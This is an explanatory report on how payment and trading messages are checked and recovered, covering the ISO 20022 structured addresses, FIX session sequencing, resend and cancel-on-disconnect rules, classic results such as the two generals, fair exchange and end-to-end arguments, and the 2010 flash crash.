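Suppose the London supplier has an office in Cuba Street. A program that screens free text for countries under sanctions may stop the payment because it finds the word "Cuba". In a structured address, the country field contains GB, and the program can check that field alone. It can also reject an address that has no town or has a country code that does not exist. If invoice number 1234 has its own field, the supplier's software can match the payment to the invoice without a clerk. None of these checks can show that the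 address or the invoice is genuine.

Banks could use either format for several years. On 22 November 2025 Swift withdrew the MT 103 and other core payment instructions, according to Tazapay's *ISO 20022 November 2026 Deadline*. Swift (2026) reported that more than 98 per cent of payment instructions used ISO 20022 by August 2026.

Much of the data in the new messages was still in the old form. According to Swift, about 61 per cent of payments in April 2026 had an unstructured address for the payer and about 63 per cent had one for the payee. Swift had planned to stop accepting such addresses after 14 November 2026. Banks could use a fully structured address or a hybrid one, which keeps some free text but must give at least the town and country in their own fields.

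Swift said it could not offer a workaround for banks that were late, because the address information has to come from wherever the payment starts. Banks may therefore have to correct their customer records, and their business customers may have to change their payment software. Payment Expert (2026) put the average institution's spending on preparations at about $20 million.

On 27 August 2026 Swift postponed the address deadline and all the other payment changes planned for November after several banking communities asked for more time. It promised an update on the new timing by December 2026. Banks that are ready can send structured addresses, but they can't yet rely on receiving them.

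## FIX since 1992: sequence numbers and recovery in electronic trading

A bank can ask Swift for a warning if a normal message has not arrived within 100 minutes, and it can usually still make the payment after that. But an order to buy shares may be out of date within seconds because the price has moved. FIX, the protocol that carries such orders, therefore has to recover quickly from lost messages and let a trader decide that a lost order is no longer worth sending.

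Traders first wrote FIX to reduce errors, not to gain speed. In *A World Without FIX*, Tim Healy recalls taking orders by fax and telephone, when he had to decipher clients' lists and call back to confirm them. He still remembers mishearing a client and trading the wrong thing. According to Healy, Fidelity and Salomon Brothers wanted to send each other orders electronically to make such mistakes less common.

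Some brokers already had electronic systems, but a firm that wanted to trade with five brokers needed five systems, sometimes with a separate network and screen for each, according to Kaye's *The story of the FIX trading protocol*. Asset managers typically had up to 100 brokers to choose from. In WatersTechnology's *WorldStreet's Lamoureux*, Bob Lamoureux, a co-author of FIX who worked at Fidelity, remembers 184 communications lines coming into its trading floor. FIX began in 1992 as a link between the two firms, and by the mid-1990s other firms could adopt it.

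FIX also included its own rules for numbering and recovering messages because, according to OnixS, which sells FIX software, a reliable way to transport them did not really exist in 1994. Today FIX usually runs over TCP, the Internet's standard method for delivering a stream of data completely and in order. But TCP's guarantee ends when the connection does, so if the line fails just after a fund sends an order, TCP can't show whether the broker's trading program received it. FIX's numbers continue from one connection to the next, so the two sides can compare them when they reconnect.

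A FIX message is a row of numbered fields. Part of an order from a fund to its broker might read `35=D|34=7|49=FUND|56=BROKER|11=A17|55=XYZ|54=1|38=1000|40=2|44=20`. This is message number 7 from FUND to BROKER. It places a new order, numbered A17, to buy 1,000 shares of XYZ at 20 dollars or less.

### Logging on and staying connected

The FIX Trading Community's (2020) standard for FIX sessions requires each side to keep two counters, one for the next message it will send and one for the next it expects to receive. Both start at 1 when a session begins. A session often lasts one trading day and can include several connections.

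The fund's computer opens each connection with a Logon message. The message contains a company identifier, or CompID, for each side, and the firms agree on these in advance. It also gives a heartbeat interval, say 30 seconds, and may include a password. If the broker's computer accepts, it replies with its own Logon. Every later message must carry the same pair of CompIDs.

If the CompIDs in a Logon are wrong, the broker's computer should cut the connection without explaining why, since an explanation could help an intruder. It should do the same if someone tries to log on under a CompID already in use, because an ordinary refusal would use up a sequence number and could put the genuine session's numbering out of sync.

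When one side has nothing to send, it sends a Heartbeat message often enough for the other to receive one within the heartbeat interval. If nothing arrives in time, the other side sends a Test Request containing an identifier that the reply must repeat. This is a stronger test than an ordinary heartbeat, because a faulty program may keep sending heartbeats after it has stopped working properly. If no valid reply comes within about 1.2 to 2 times the heartbeat interval, the side that sent the request should end the connection.

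Each message also contains its transmission time. If this differs too much from the receiver's clock, the receiver rejects the message and logs out. Firms may allow a difference of a few seconds for fast trading or several minutes for some slower systems. The check can detect a wrong clock or a long delay on the line, but not an hour that an order spent queued inside the fund's own system, because the sender adds the timestamp when the order leaves the queue.

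The two sides end a connection normally by exchanging Logout messages. The side that receives the first Logout can ask for any messages it missed before it confirms.

### Finding and filling a gap

FIX sessions follow what the standard calls an "optimistic model". The sender assumes that its messages arrive, and the receiver's session software does not acknowledge each one, unlike AS2 software, which returns signed receipts. The receiver asks the sender to resend messages only when it detects a gap in the sequence numbers.

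Suppose the broker has processed message 4 and expects message 5, but the next one it receives is 8. It sends a Resend Request for everything from 5 onwards. The fund's computer looks up what it sent:

| Number | Original message | Response to the Resend Request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Heartbeat | Gap fill: the next number will be 7 |
| 6 | Test Request | Nothing further, as the gap fill covers it |
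| 7 | Order A17: buy 1,000 XYZ | The same order, still number 7, with a possible-duplicate mark |
| 8 | Order A18: sell 500 XYZ | The same order, still number 8, with a possible-duplicate mark |

An old heartbeat is no longer useful, and an old Test Request could trigger an unnecessary reply, so the fund's computer doesn't resend them. It sends one gap fill, numbered 5, which moves the broker's counter to 7, and then resends the two orders.

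The broker had not acted on order A18 when it first arrived. Doing so might have meant selling shares that the fund had not yet bought, so FIX requires the receiver to process messages in order. The broker could instead have kept message 8 and asked only for 5 to 7. That would avoid repeating A18, but the broker's software would have to store messages that arrive early.

The possible-duplicate mark shows that the old number is deliberate. If the broker has already processed message 7, it ignores the copy. If a message arrives without this mark and with a lower number than expected, the two sides disagree about what has already happened. In that case, OnixS's *Session Protocol* strongly recommends ending the session and having people investigate.

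Under this model, the receiver doesn't have to reply to every message, but it can't detect a loss until another message arrives. If order A18 were the last of the morning and it disappeared, the broker would see no gap in the sequence numbers. Heartbeats help because they also use sequence numbers. With a 30-second interval, the next heartbeat should reveal the missing order within about half a minute, provided the connection still works.

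When the broker's trading program handles an order, it also sends the fund an Execution Report, which can confirm that the broker has accepted, refused or carried out the order. The fund needs this reply more than an acknowledgement of delivery, which FIX leaves out.

### Orders that are too old to repeat

The fund does not have to repeat order A17. Suppose the connection was down for ten minutes and XYZ fell to 15 dollars on bad news. The order to buy at up to 20 dollars would still be valid, and the broker would probably carry it out at once, but the fund may no longer want the shares. The fund's computer can use a gap fill to skip the order, as it does with heartbeats. Under the standard, the sender is responsible for the results of repeating or not repeating a message.

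Reports of completed trades do not go out of date in this way. If the broker bought the shares before the line failed, the fund owns them and needs the report, however late it arrives.

FIXP, a newer FIX protocol for high-speed trading, lets firms set different delivery rules for each direction. *FIX Performance Session Layer (FIXP) Online* (Furuhed, Rosenborg and colleagues) describes a "recoverable" flow, which delivers every message exactly once, and an "idempotent" flow, which delivers each message at most once. An exchange can use the recoverable flow for trade reports and the idempotent flow for orders. If there is a gap in the order numbers, the exchange immediately tells the trader's program which numbers it has not acted on and keeps accepting later orders. The trader's program can then send the missing orders under new numbers, send different orders or do nothing. To save space,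 most FIXP messages don't include their number, so both sides have to count messages to keep track of it.

In *Question on FIXP*, a thread on the FIX Trading Community's forum, a reply to Jim explains that trading systems on the older protocol already use gap fills to avoid reprocessing stale orders. Jim had described an exchange that goes further. After a disconnection, it sends a fresh list of trades and open orders instead of recovering individual messages, so a trader's program gets the current position without working through the history. Such a list would be similarly useful to an AI agent that resumes after an interruption, since some of its earlier instructions may no longer make sense.

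### Repeating a message and repeating an order

In the example, the fund's session software repeated message 7 because the broker asked for it. The copy kept its number, so the broker's session software could recognise it. The fund's trading program may also resend an order without a request from the broker, and then the session rules give much less protection.

Suppose order A17 arrives and no sequence numbers are missing, but the fund gets no Execution Report. The order may be stuck in the broker's systems. After a while, the fund's trading program sends A17 again. The fund's session software gives this copy the next free number, say 12, and the session software on both sides treats it as a new message.

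The copy can carry a possible-resend mark. OnixS's *Message Delivery* explains that the receiving program must then check the order number and other details to see whether it already has the order. If the broker's program doesn't do this, it may buy 2,000 shares instead of 1,000. The session records would show no errors, because every message had the right sequence number and none was missing.

If a trader at the fund gives up waiting and enters a new order, A19, for the same shares, even a careful broker can't recognise it as a duplicate. Asking for the status of A17 first is safer.

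The standard lets firms agree to use permanent order identifiers, and to act on each one only once, as an alternative to the possible-resend mark. It also lets them decide how long a program should wait before trying again.

Resetting the counters can also cause trouble. One side can force the other's counter to a new value without supplying the missing messages. Cboe's *Sequence Reset*, part of the exchange operator's instructions to its members, permits this only as a last resort and always by human intervention, because it makes automatic recovery impossible. Some firms also agree to restart both counters at 1 when they log on. The FIX Trading Community warns that unless both sides are set up for this, it could cause an overfill, in which a client buys or sells more than it ordered.

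### Unreadable messages and refused orders

Each FIX message ends with a checksum. The sender's software adds up the numerical values of the characters before the checksum field, divides the total by 256 and keeps the remainder. The receiver repeats the calculation. This detects many accidental changes, but it would miss a fault that turned a price of 21 into 12, because the total would be the same. Like a bare hash, the checksum also does not protect against tampering.

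If a message's checksum or stated length is wrong, the receiver discards the message and does not advance its sequence counter. The next good message then reveals a gap in the numbering, and the receiver asks the sender to resend what is missing. This works when the fault occurred in transmission. If the sender's software caused it, every copy may have the same fault, so the standard recommends that receivers watch for an endless loop of resend requests.

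A message can also arrive undamaged but lack a required field. The receiver then sends a session-level Reject and advances its sequence counter, because a resent copy would lack the field too. Such a reject usually means someone made a programming error or misunderstood what the firms agreed.

A correctly written order can still be unacceptable, perhaps because the fund has reached its credit limit. The broker's trading program refuses such an order with an Execution Report. Pre-trade controls, which can automatically block an order before it reaches the market, also check orders that the session software has already passed. The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, for instance, checks a message's format and login first, then the account and instrument, and finally applies further checks in its trading engine.

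Cboe's *Reject Message Fields* describes refused orders as normal but says that session-level rejects should be extremely rare once a member is trading live. A trading program therefore needs to treat the two differently. A sudden run of session-level rejects is a good reason to stop and call a programmer, while a refused order requires a trading decision. A program that retries after every refusal could send the same unacceptable order thousands of times.

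### Proving who sent an order

A CompID doesn't prove who sent a message, because anyone who can reach the broker's computer can put FUND in the sender field. The Logon message has fields for a username and password, but the standard recommends against sending a plain password, which is easy to copy from an unprotected line. FIX once had its own method for encrypting message contents, but the FIX Trading Community has discouraged it since version 4.3.

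Firms now protect the whole connection with TLS, which also secures HTTPS websites. The FIX Trading Community's *FIX-over-TLS (FIXS)* lists a release candidate of its TLS rules from August 2017 and the final standard from February 2021, more than two decades after FIX began. The group's *FIX-over-TLS (FIXS) Online* requires TLS for any FIX session that lacks equivalent protection.

Each side can check the other's certificate against a copy it received earlier by a secure route, as AS2 partners do. Alternatively, the broker can prove its identity with a certificate and the fund can log on with a password inside the encrypted connection. Trading Technologies' *Managing FIX Sessions* describes a service of the second type, which checks the client's CompID and password but does not use client certificates.

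The broker must also check that a client's proven identity matches the label on its orders. Otherwise, one client could connect with its own valid certificate and send orders in another client's name. This check can be hard because a separate program often handles TLS and may have no way to pass the client's identity to the trading system. One solution is to give each client its own channel, so that the trading system can identify each client by its channel.

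Even with all this, a broker may struggle to prove later that the fund sent a particular order. TLS protects messages in transit with secret keys that both ends of the connection share, but it doesn't sign each order. If the fund denies sending A17, the broker can produce only its own log, whereas an AS2 user would have a signed order.

Intermediaries weaken the evidence further. If an order passes through a trading hub, TLS protects the connection from the fund to the hub and, separately, the one from the hub to the broker. The broker knows that the message came from the hub, but must rely on the hub to identify the client that sent it. FIX lets each intermediary add its name, the time and a reference number to the message, which creates a useful but unsigned trail.

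The FIX Trading Community acknowledges that firms using a hub may need end-to-end protection and could sign each message, but it leaves this out of its minimum requirements. Speed is probably part of the reason. TLS typically does its slow public-key calculations when a connection opens, whereas signatures would require one for every order. Signatures would also complicate recovery, because a repeated message has a new sending time and checksum, so a signature covering the whole message would no longer match.

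Traders rely instead on contracts and on several parties keeping records. CME Group, which runs futures exchanges in the United States, offers a "drop copy" service. Software AG's *Drop Copy session support* describes it as sending real-time copies of Execution Reports and acknowledgements, so that users can monitor orders that a clearing firm guarantees. A broker would struggle to invent a trade, because it would also have to appear in the exchange's records and a clearing firm's copy. But these records don't show who at the fund decided to place the order.

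### Test orders, lost connections and mass cancellation

A test program with a valid password can send real orders by mistake. To prevent this, the Logon message has a field that marks a session as a test. A live system should end any session marked as a test, and a test system should end any session marked as live. The FIX Trading Community warns that skipping this check may lead to financial losses. But the check fails if a programmer connects a test program to the live system and forgets to mark the session as a test, because its Logon then looks the same as a live program's.

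When a trading firm's connection breaks, its unfilled orders stay in the market, where other traders can still accept them, but the firm can no longer change them. Many exchanges therefore offer cancel-on-disconnect, which withdraws these orders when the connection fails.

According to CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect*, the exchange sends a Test Request if it receives nothing for longer than the heartbeat interval. If it still receives nothing by the end of the next interval, it closes the connection and starts cancelling open orders. With a 30-second interval, those orders could therefore stay open for about a minute after messages stop.

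CME doesn't cancel orders that the trader meant to last beyond the day, and it can't cancel any orders during certain periods before the market opens. It also can't undo a trade made before the cancellation. A normal logout doesn't trigger the service, so a trader who logs out properly may leave orders in the market. CME offers the service on a best-efforts basis and tells customers to check their orders after an unexpected disconnection.

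Exchanges differ on whether to make this protection automatic. CME switches it on for new CompIDs, while traders on the cryptocurrency exchange Deribit must choose it, according to the exchange's *Cancel On Disconnect*. There is a case for leaving the choice to traders, because cancelling isn't always safer. With the protection on, a brief network fault could cancel an open order that would limit a firm's losses if prices fell.

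Since version 4.3, FIX has let a firm that is still connected cancel many orders with a single message. B2BITS's *Order Mass Cancel Request (q)* lists the possible scopes, from orders for one type of security to all the firm's orders on that connection. The request cancels only the part of each order that has not yet traded, so trades already made still stand.

Mass cancellation alone doesn't stop a program from sending new orders. Cancel-on-disconnect doesn't help if a faulty program stays connected and keeps sending messages, as Knight Capital's did in 2012. Cboe's *Purge Request Message Fields* describes a command that can combine mass cancellation with a lockout that lasts until the firm resets it.

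## What can be proved from messages alone: research from the 1970s to 2000

EDI software doesn't acknowledge an acknowledgement, because the replies would never end. Swift leaves each bank to work out whether a repeated payment is a duplicate, and FIX leaves each trading firm to decide whether a lost order is still worth sending. While banks and traders were building these systems, computer scientists proved that some of these problems can't be solved by exchanging messages, whatever the format, and showed why the endpoints should handle others.

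### The two generals

Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the messenger takes an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or be captured. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, credit this problem to the computer scientist Jim Gray, who described it in 1978.

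General A sends "Let's attack at dawn", and the message arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so A won't attack without a reply. B replies but can't tell whether the reply got through, and knows that A won't attack without it. B therefore needs A to acknowledge the reply, and A then needs B to acknowledge that acknowledgement.

A longer exchange doesn't help. Halpern and Moses prove this by induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack. If there are none, B doesn't know about the plan. Suppose k messages are too few but k + 1 are enough. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if that message gets lost. The last message therefore makes no difference, and k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

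The same result follows from what each general knows. Let p be the fact that A wants to attack at dawn, and let K<sub>B</sub>p mean "B knows p". The first message produces K<sub>B</sub>p. The reply adds a second level, K<sub>A</sub>K<sub>B</sub>p, meaning that A knows that B knows p. A guaranteed joint attack requires all of the infinitely many levels, which Halpern and Moses call common knowledge. Each delivered message adds at most one level, so no finite number of messages can produce common knowledge.

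A manufacturer and a contractor have the generals' problem if the manufacturer will close its assembly line on Monday only if it is certain the contractor will come to refit it, and the contractor will travel only if it is certain the line will be closed. Most businesses avoid this problem because they don't need certainty on both sides. One company can act first and accept a small risk. If each message has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting lost, sending three copies leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance that none arrives. Halpern and Moses also show that weaker kinds of coordination are often possible, such as both sides acting eventually or within a fixed time of each other. Someone has to bear the remaining risk, which is one reason trading partners agree in advance what a missing reply means.

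### Fair exchange

The generals trust each other, and only the messenger is unreliable. In trade, the network may work perfectly while the other party cheats.

Suppose a manufacturer and a supplier have agreed on a one-year contract and need to exchange signatures. If the manufacturer signs first, the supplier can hold on to the signed copy while it looks for a better offer. An AS2 user who reads an order and then withholds the signed receipt exploits the same problem.

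In *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner set three requirements for a fair exchange. If both parties are honest and want to complete it, each must receive the other's item. An honest party must always reach a definite end, either success or abandonment. If someone cheats, no honest party may gain or lose anything valuable.

Even and Yacobi are credited with proving in 1980 that two parties who distrust each other can't guarantee a fair exchange without a trusted third party. Suppose they could, and that A first has enough information to use B's item after round n. B would send the decisive part only if it had already obtained A's item in an earlier round. B could then have stopped after that earlier round, holding both items while A had nothing usable, so the exchange wasn't fair.

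The proof assumes that each item is useful only as a whole. It holds even though the network in this model eventually delivers every message. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange remains impossible in a synchronous system, where delays have a known limit, unless the system contains a process that everyone trusts in advance.

The simplest solution is for both parties to send their items to a trustee, who checks them and passes them on. The trustee then has to handle every exchange. So-called optimistic protocols involve the trustee only when something goes wrong. Pagnia and colleagues describe one way to sell a digital product:

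1. The vendor encrypts the product with a random key, R, and encrypts R so that only the trustee can read it.
2. The vendor sends both to the customer, with a signed description of the deal.
3. The customer checks the signature and pays.
4. The vendor sends R. If it doesn't, the customer can ask the trustee to recover R.

If the vendor encrypted rubbish, the trustee can't produce the product but can prove that the vendor cheated. The dispute may then have to go to court, which Pagnia and colleagues rank as a weaker form of fairness because lawsuits are expensive and uncertain.

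Keeping the trustee in reserve has another drawback. Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* (2003) that in any fair, optimistic and timely protocol, a signer who holds off from calling the trustee gives the other side an advantage. For a while, the other side can choose whether the contract takes effect.

The trustee also needs a description precise enough to check. It can compare a standard software package with a published hash, but it can't test a promise of "high performance". In another example from Pagnia and colleagues, a buyer wants a text that contains certain keywords and supplies a program to look for them. A seller who reads that program can string the keywords together in a worthless text, and the trustee will approve the exchange.

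### Checking at the endpoints

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains why making a network more reliable often doesn't reduce the work the endpoints have to do. Its main example is copying a file from computer A's disk to computer B's. The network may lose or damage part of the file. But A's disk may also return the wrong data, a program on either computer may make a copying mistake, a processor or memory chip may fail briefly, or either computer may crash halfway through.

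A perfect network removes only the first of these dangers. Alternatively, B can write the file to its disk, read it back, calculate a checksum and send the checksum to A. If it matches the one stored with the original, the transfer is complete. Otherwise A tries again. This check can detect errors from the disks and the programs as well as the network, so the file transfer program needs it however good the network is.

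At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), data passed between local networks through computers called gateways. The system checked data on each hop between gateways but did not protect it while it sat in a gateway's memory. Programmers assumed that the checks made the whole route reliable. Then a faulty gateway began to swap a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it handled. It damaged some of the source files of an operating system, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old printouts.

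Saltzer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to acknowledgements. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the Internet, confirmed each delivery, but this was of little use to applications. Applications needed a reply showing whether the receiving program had acted on the message, and only that program could answer "I did it" or "I didn't". EDI's purchase order acknowledgement and FIX's Execution Report are replies of this kind.

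Checks inside the network are still useful. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives complete about 37 per cent of the time, and a file of 1,000 messages almost never does. Retries within the network can't guarantee the result, but they save a great deal of work.

Designers also have to decide where the ends are. On a telephone call, a short gap is better than a delay because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a word. Accuracy matters more in a recorded message, since the listener can't ask. For a bank transfer, the choice of ends determines what a check can find. A check between two banks' computers would confirm that 90,000 dollars arrived as 90,000, but only a check with the customer would find that the invoice was for 10,000.

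### Permitted transactions and separate duties

In April 1987 David Clark, who co-wrote the end-to-end paper, and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed rules for the endpoints. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they suggested that earlier research had concentrated on the secrecy the military needed and neglected the integrity businesses needed. Their policy combined well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail.

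A well-formed transaction changes data only through an approved procedure that keeps the records consistent. To pay the supplier 10,000 dollars, a clerk runs a procedure that subtracts that amount from both the manufacturer's cash balance and its debt to the supplier. The clerk can't edit the cash balance directly. The computer keeps a list of permitted combinations of user, procedure and data, and blocks all others.

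But a company can follow an approved procedure and still pay for goods that never arrived. To keep the company's records consistent with what is in its warehouse, Clark and Wilson split a purchase among several people. One authorises the order, another records the delivery, a third records the invoice, and a fourth authorises payment. An employee who invents an order then needs someone else to report a delivery that did not happen.

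Two employees can still conspire. Clark and Wilson suggested assigning tasks at random, so that conspirators can't count on getting the ones they need.

The computer enforces the list of permissions, but people have to certify that each procedure is correct and that the list separates the duties. An outsider such as the bank can verify less. It can require and check two signatures on a payment, but it can't tell whether the second person read the invoice or whether one person holds both keys.

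### The confused deputy

Separating duties is difficult when one program acts for several people. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, which translates programs into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a company directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there.

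The same directory held the billing records. A customer gave the compiler the name of the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the company's bills.

The operating system had correctly identified the compiler and its permissions. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, with no way to specify which one it was using. Checking for the name of the billing file would not have protected the other sensitive files in the directory. Banning writes to the whole directory would have blocked customers with a legitimate reason to write there.

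Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a reference to a particular object that also carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and Tymshare would give the compiler another for the statistics. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it by typing its name.

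The same problem can arise with payments. Suppose a bill-paying service can draw on any customer's account, and one customer enters another's account number. If the service relies on its own broad permission, the wrong customer pays. The bank can prevent this by requiring each request to include the account owner's permission and refusing any request that lacks it.

*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) later gave the first formal definition of freedom from such attacks in terms of programs, and proved that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control. Capabilities help most when the request determines which permission the program should use. A program that holds several permissions and chooses among them after reading an outsider's text can still choose the wrong one.

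### What a monitor can enforce

Another safeguard is to watch a program and stop it before it breaks a rule. Fred Schneider of Cornell University worked out the limits of this approach in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). His monitors can block a program's next step based only on the steps it has taken so far, not on what it will do later or would have done with different data.

Such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets two conditions. Whether a run of the program complies must depend on that run alone, and every run that breaks the policy must do so at a definite step, after which nothing can put it right. The second condition means that if a run σ breaks the policy, there must be some i such that every possible continuation of its first i steps, σ[1..i], breaks it too. Computer scientists call a policy that meets both conditions a safety property. Pagnia and colleagues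 describe this informally as "something bad will never happen".

A daily spending limit is a safety property. Suppose the limit is 10,000 dollars, and a program pays 6,000 and then 3,000. When it tries to pay another 2,000, the monitor adds up the payments, gets 11,000 and blocks the last one.

No finite record of messages can show a breach of the rule "every valid order eventually gets a reply", because a reply could still come after an hour of silence, or a year. This is a liveness property, a rule that something good will eventually happen. A ten-minute deadline would let the monitor detect a breach but not prevent one, since it can't stop time from passing or reply for the supplier.

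A monitor also can't enforce some secrecy rules, but for a different reason. Deciding whether a program's messages reveal anything about a customer's file requires knowing what the program would have sent if the file had been different, and a single run doesn't show that. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "send nothing after reading the file", but this also blocks harmless messages.

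According to Pagnia and colleagues, strict fairness in an exchange is also a safety property. It requires that an honest party never end the protocol without an item while the other party has both. A trustee can enforce this because it holds the items and can refuse to release either. But it can also satisfy the rule by never completing an exchange, just as a bank that makes no payments never exceeds a spending limit. A useful system therefore also needs some assurance that it will do its job, which a monitor of this kind can't provide.

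A policy must meet Schneider's condition to be enforceable, but meeting it isn't enough. "Never pay a false invoice" meets the condition, since a wrongful payment happens at a definite moment. But a monitor that has access only to the program's messages can't enforce this policy if false invoices look the same as genuine ones, because it can't distinguish the payments it should stop.

### Rules about what an agent believes

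In the 1990s researchers designed languages for software agents, programs that would exchange information and negotiate for their users. KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) came out of a US research programme early in the decade. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) published a rival, FIPA-ACL, in 1997. Both labelled each message with the kind of act it performed, such as telling, asking or requesting, so an agent could recognise a question even from a sender it had never dealt with.

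These acts were hard to define. KQML's early definitions were informal, and researchers later described its messages by what the sender and receiver believed and wanted. FIPA built such descriptions into its standard. Before an agent could properly send an "inform" message with content p, it had to believe p and not already believe that the receiver had an opinion about p. The message was intended to make the receiver believe p.

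Suppose a supplier's agent informs the manufacturer's agent that 500 brackets are in stock, and the warehouse turns out to be empty. The supplier's agent broke FIPA's rule if it was lying, but not if it was working from an old stock list. The message is the same in both cases, so the manufacturer can't tell which happened.

Michael Wooldridge's *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1998) argued that a standard needs some way to test whether a program complies with it. Testing compliance with FIPA-ACL would require establishing what the program believed. Even access to its code might not be enough, because nobody had a general method for working out the beliefs of an arbitrary program.

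Munindar Singh, in *Agent Communication Languages* (1998), added that the approach assumed too much goodwill. An agent representing a seller may have good reason to bluff, and a standard for independent companies can't require sincerity. Singh also pointed out that KQML had split into dialects, so agents from different developers often couldn't understand each other.

Singh proposed to define messages by the public commitments they create. A commitment has a debtor, who owes something, a creditor, to whom the debtor owes it, and a condition to fulfil. Suppose the supplier's agent offers up to 500 brackets at 20 dollars each until Friday. In a simplified notation, this creates:

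*C(supplier, manufacturer, accept any order for up to 500 brackets at 20 dollars received by Friday)*

The manufacturer orders 300 on Wednesday, and the supplier's agent demands 22 dollars. Anyone with the messages and the agreed rules can see that the supplier has broken its commitment, whatever its agent believed when it made the offer. The rules can also specify who may cancel a commitment, release the debtor from it or transfer it to someone else.

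This makes the promise public, but the messages still need signatures or trustworthy records if the supplier might deny sending them. They also don't show whether the supplier had 500 brackets, whether its agent had permission to offer that price, or whether the supplier will pay compensation if it breaks the promise. If the supplier accepts the order and sends a shipping notice, the message record will look complete, but someone at the manufacturer still has to open the boxes and count the brackets.

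## Trading failures from 2010 to 2022 and the controls on orders

A share trade takes effect as soon as an exchange matches two orders, so the parties can't inspect it first, as a manufacturer can inspect a delivery before paying. A program can also place thousands of orders before anyone looks at the first. In 2010, 2012 and 2022, automated orders that exchanges accepted as valid caused violent price moves or large losses. Checks at the trading firms and exchanges could have limited the damage, but many were missing or weak.

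### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, investigated jointly with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of their report.

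The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 pm in New York, orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The regulators did not name the firm. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager, which said it had not intended to disrupt the market.

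Each minute, the program was set to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same firm had used a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. These firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts between them, so they soon began to sell. Their trading raised the market's volume, and the fund manager's program responded by selling faster. Much of that volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly, which can make it seem that there are more buyers than there are. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, high-frequency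 traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

By then, buy orders had fallen to less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, the futures exchange, stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. According to FIA, a futures industry body, CME uses this pause to interrupt a chain of stop-loss orders. These orders sell automatically when the price falls to a set level, and each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. Traders can submit new orders during the pause.

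When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The fund manager's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the rest by about 2:51 while the price was recovering. The size of the sale therefore can't explain the crash by itself, and the disappearance of buyers also contributed.

### When each firm protects itself

Many individual shares fell furthest after the E-mini had begun to recover. Trading firms had set their programs to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, reported that many of these firms told the SEC's investigators they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. They couldn't trade safely on wrong data, and they did not necessarily want to trade even if the prices were right.

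Each firm had a good reason to stop trading, but when many stopped at once, few buyers remained. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23 per cent one minute and 36 per cent the next, although Berman estimated that only 25 million dollars of buying was needed to absorb the sales.

The worst prices came from placeholder quotes. Market makers, firms that must always quote a price to buy and a price to sell, often met this duty with quotes, such as one cent, that they did not expect anyone to accept. Once the serious offers to buy had gone, orders to sell at any price traded against these quotes. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) gives the example of the consulting company Accenture, whose shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50.

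The order to sell and the quote of one cent were both valid messages, so nothing at the protocol layer would have stopped the trade. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 p.m. level, so a trade at half the normal price stood. Several firms complained that they could not have known what the threshold would be. This uncertainty had made them less willing to trade during the crash, because a firm that bought shares from one trader and sold them to another could have had one trade cancelled and been left with the other.

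### Arguments about the cause

The CFTC's *Release Number 7156-15* (2015) identified another possible contributor, Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. It accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them. His program placed large orders to sell E-minis at prices above the market and kept moving them so they were unlikely to trade. Other traders would see what looked like many sellers and might lower their own prices.

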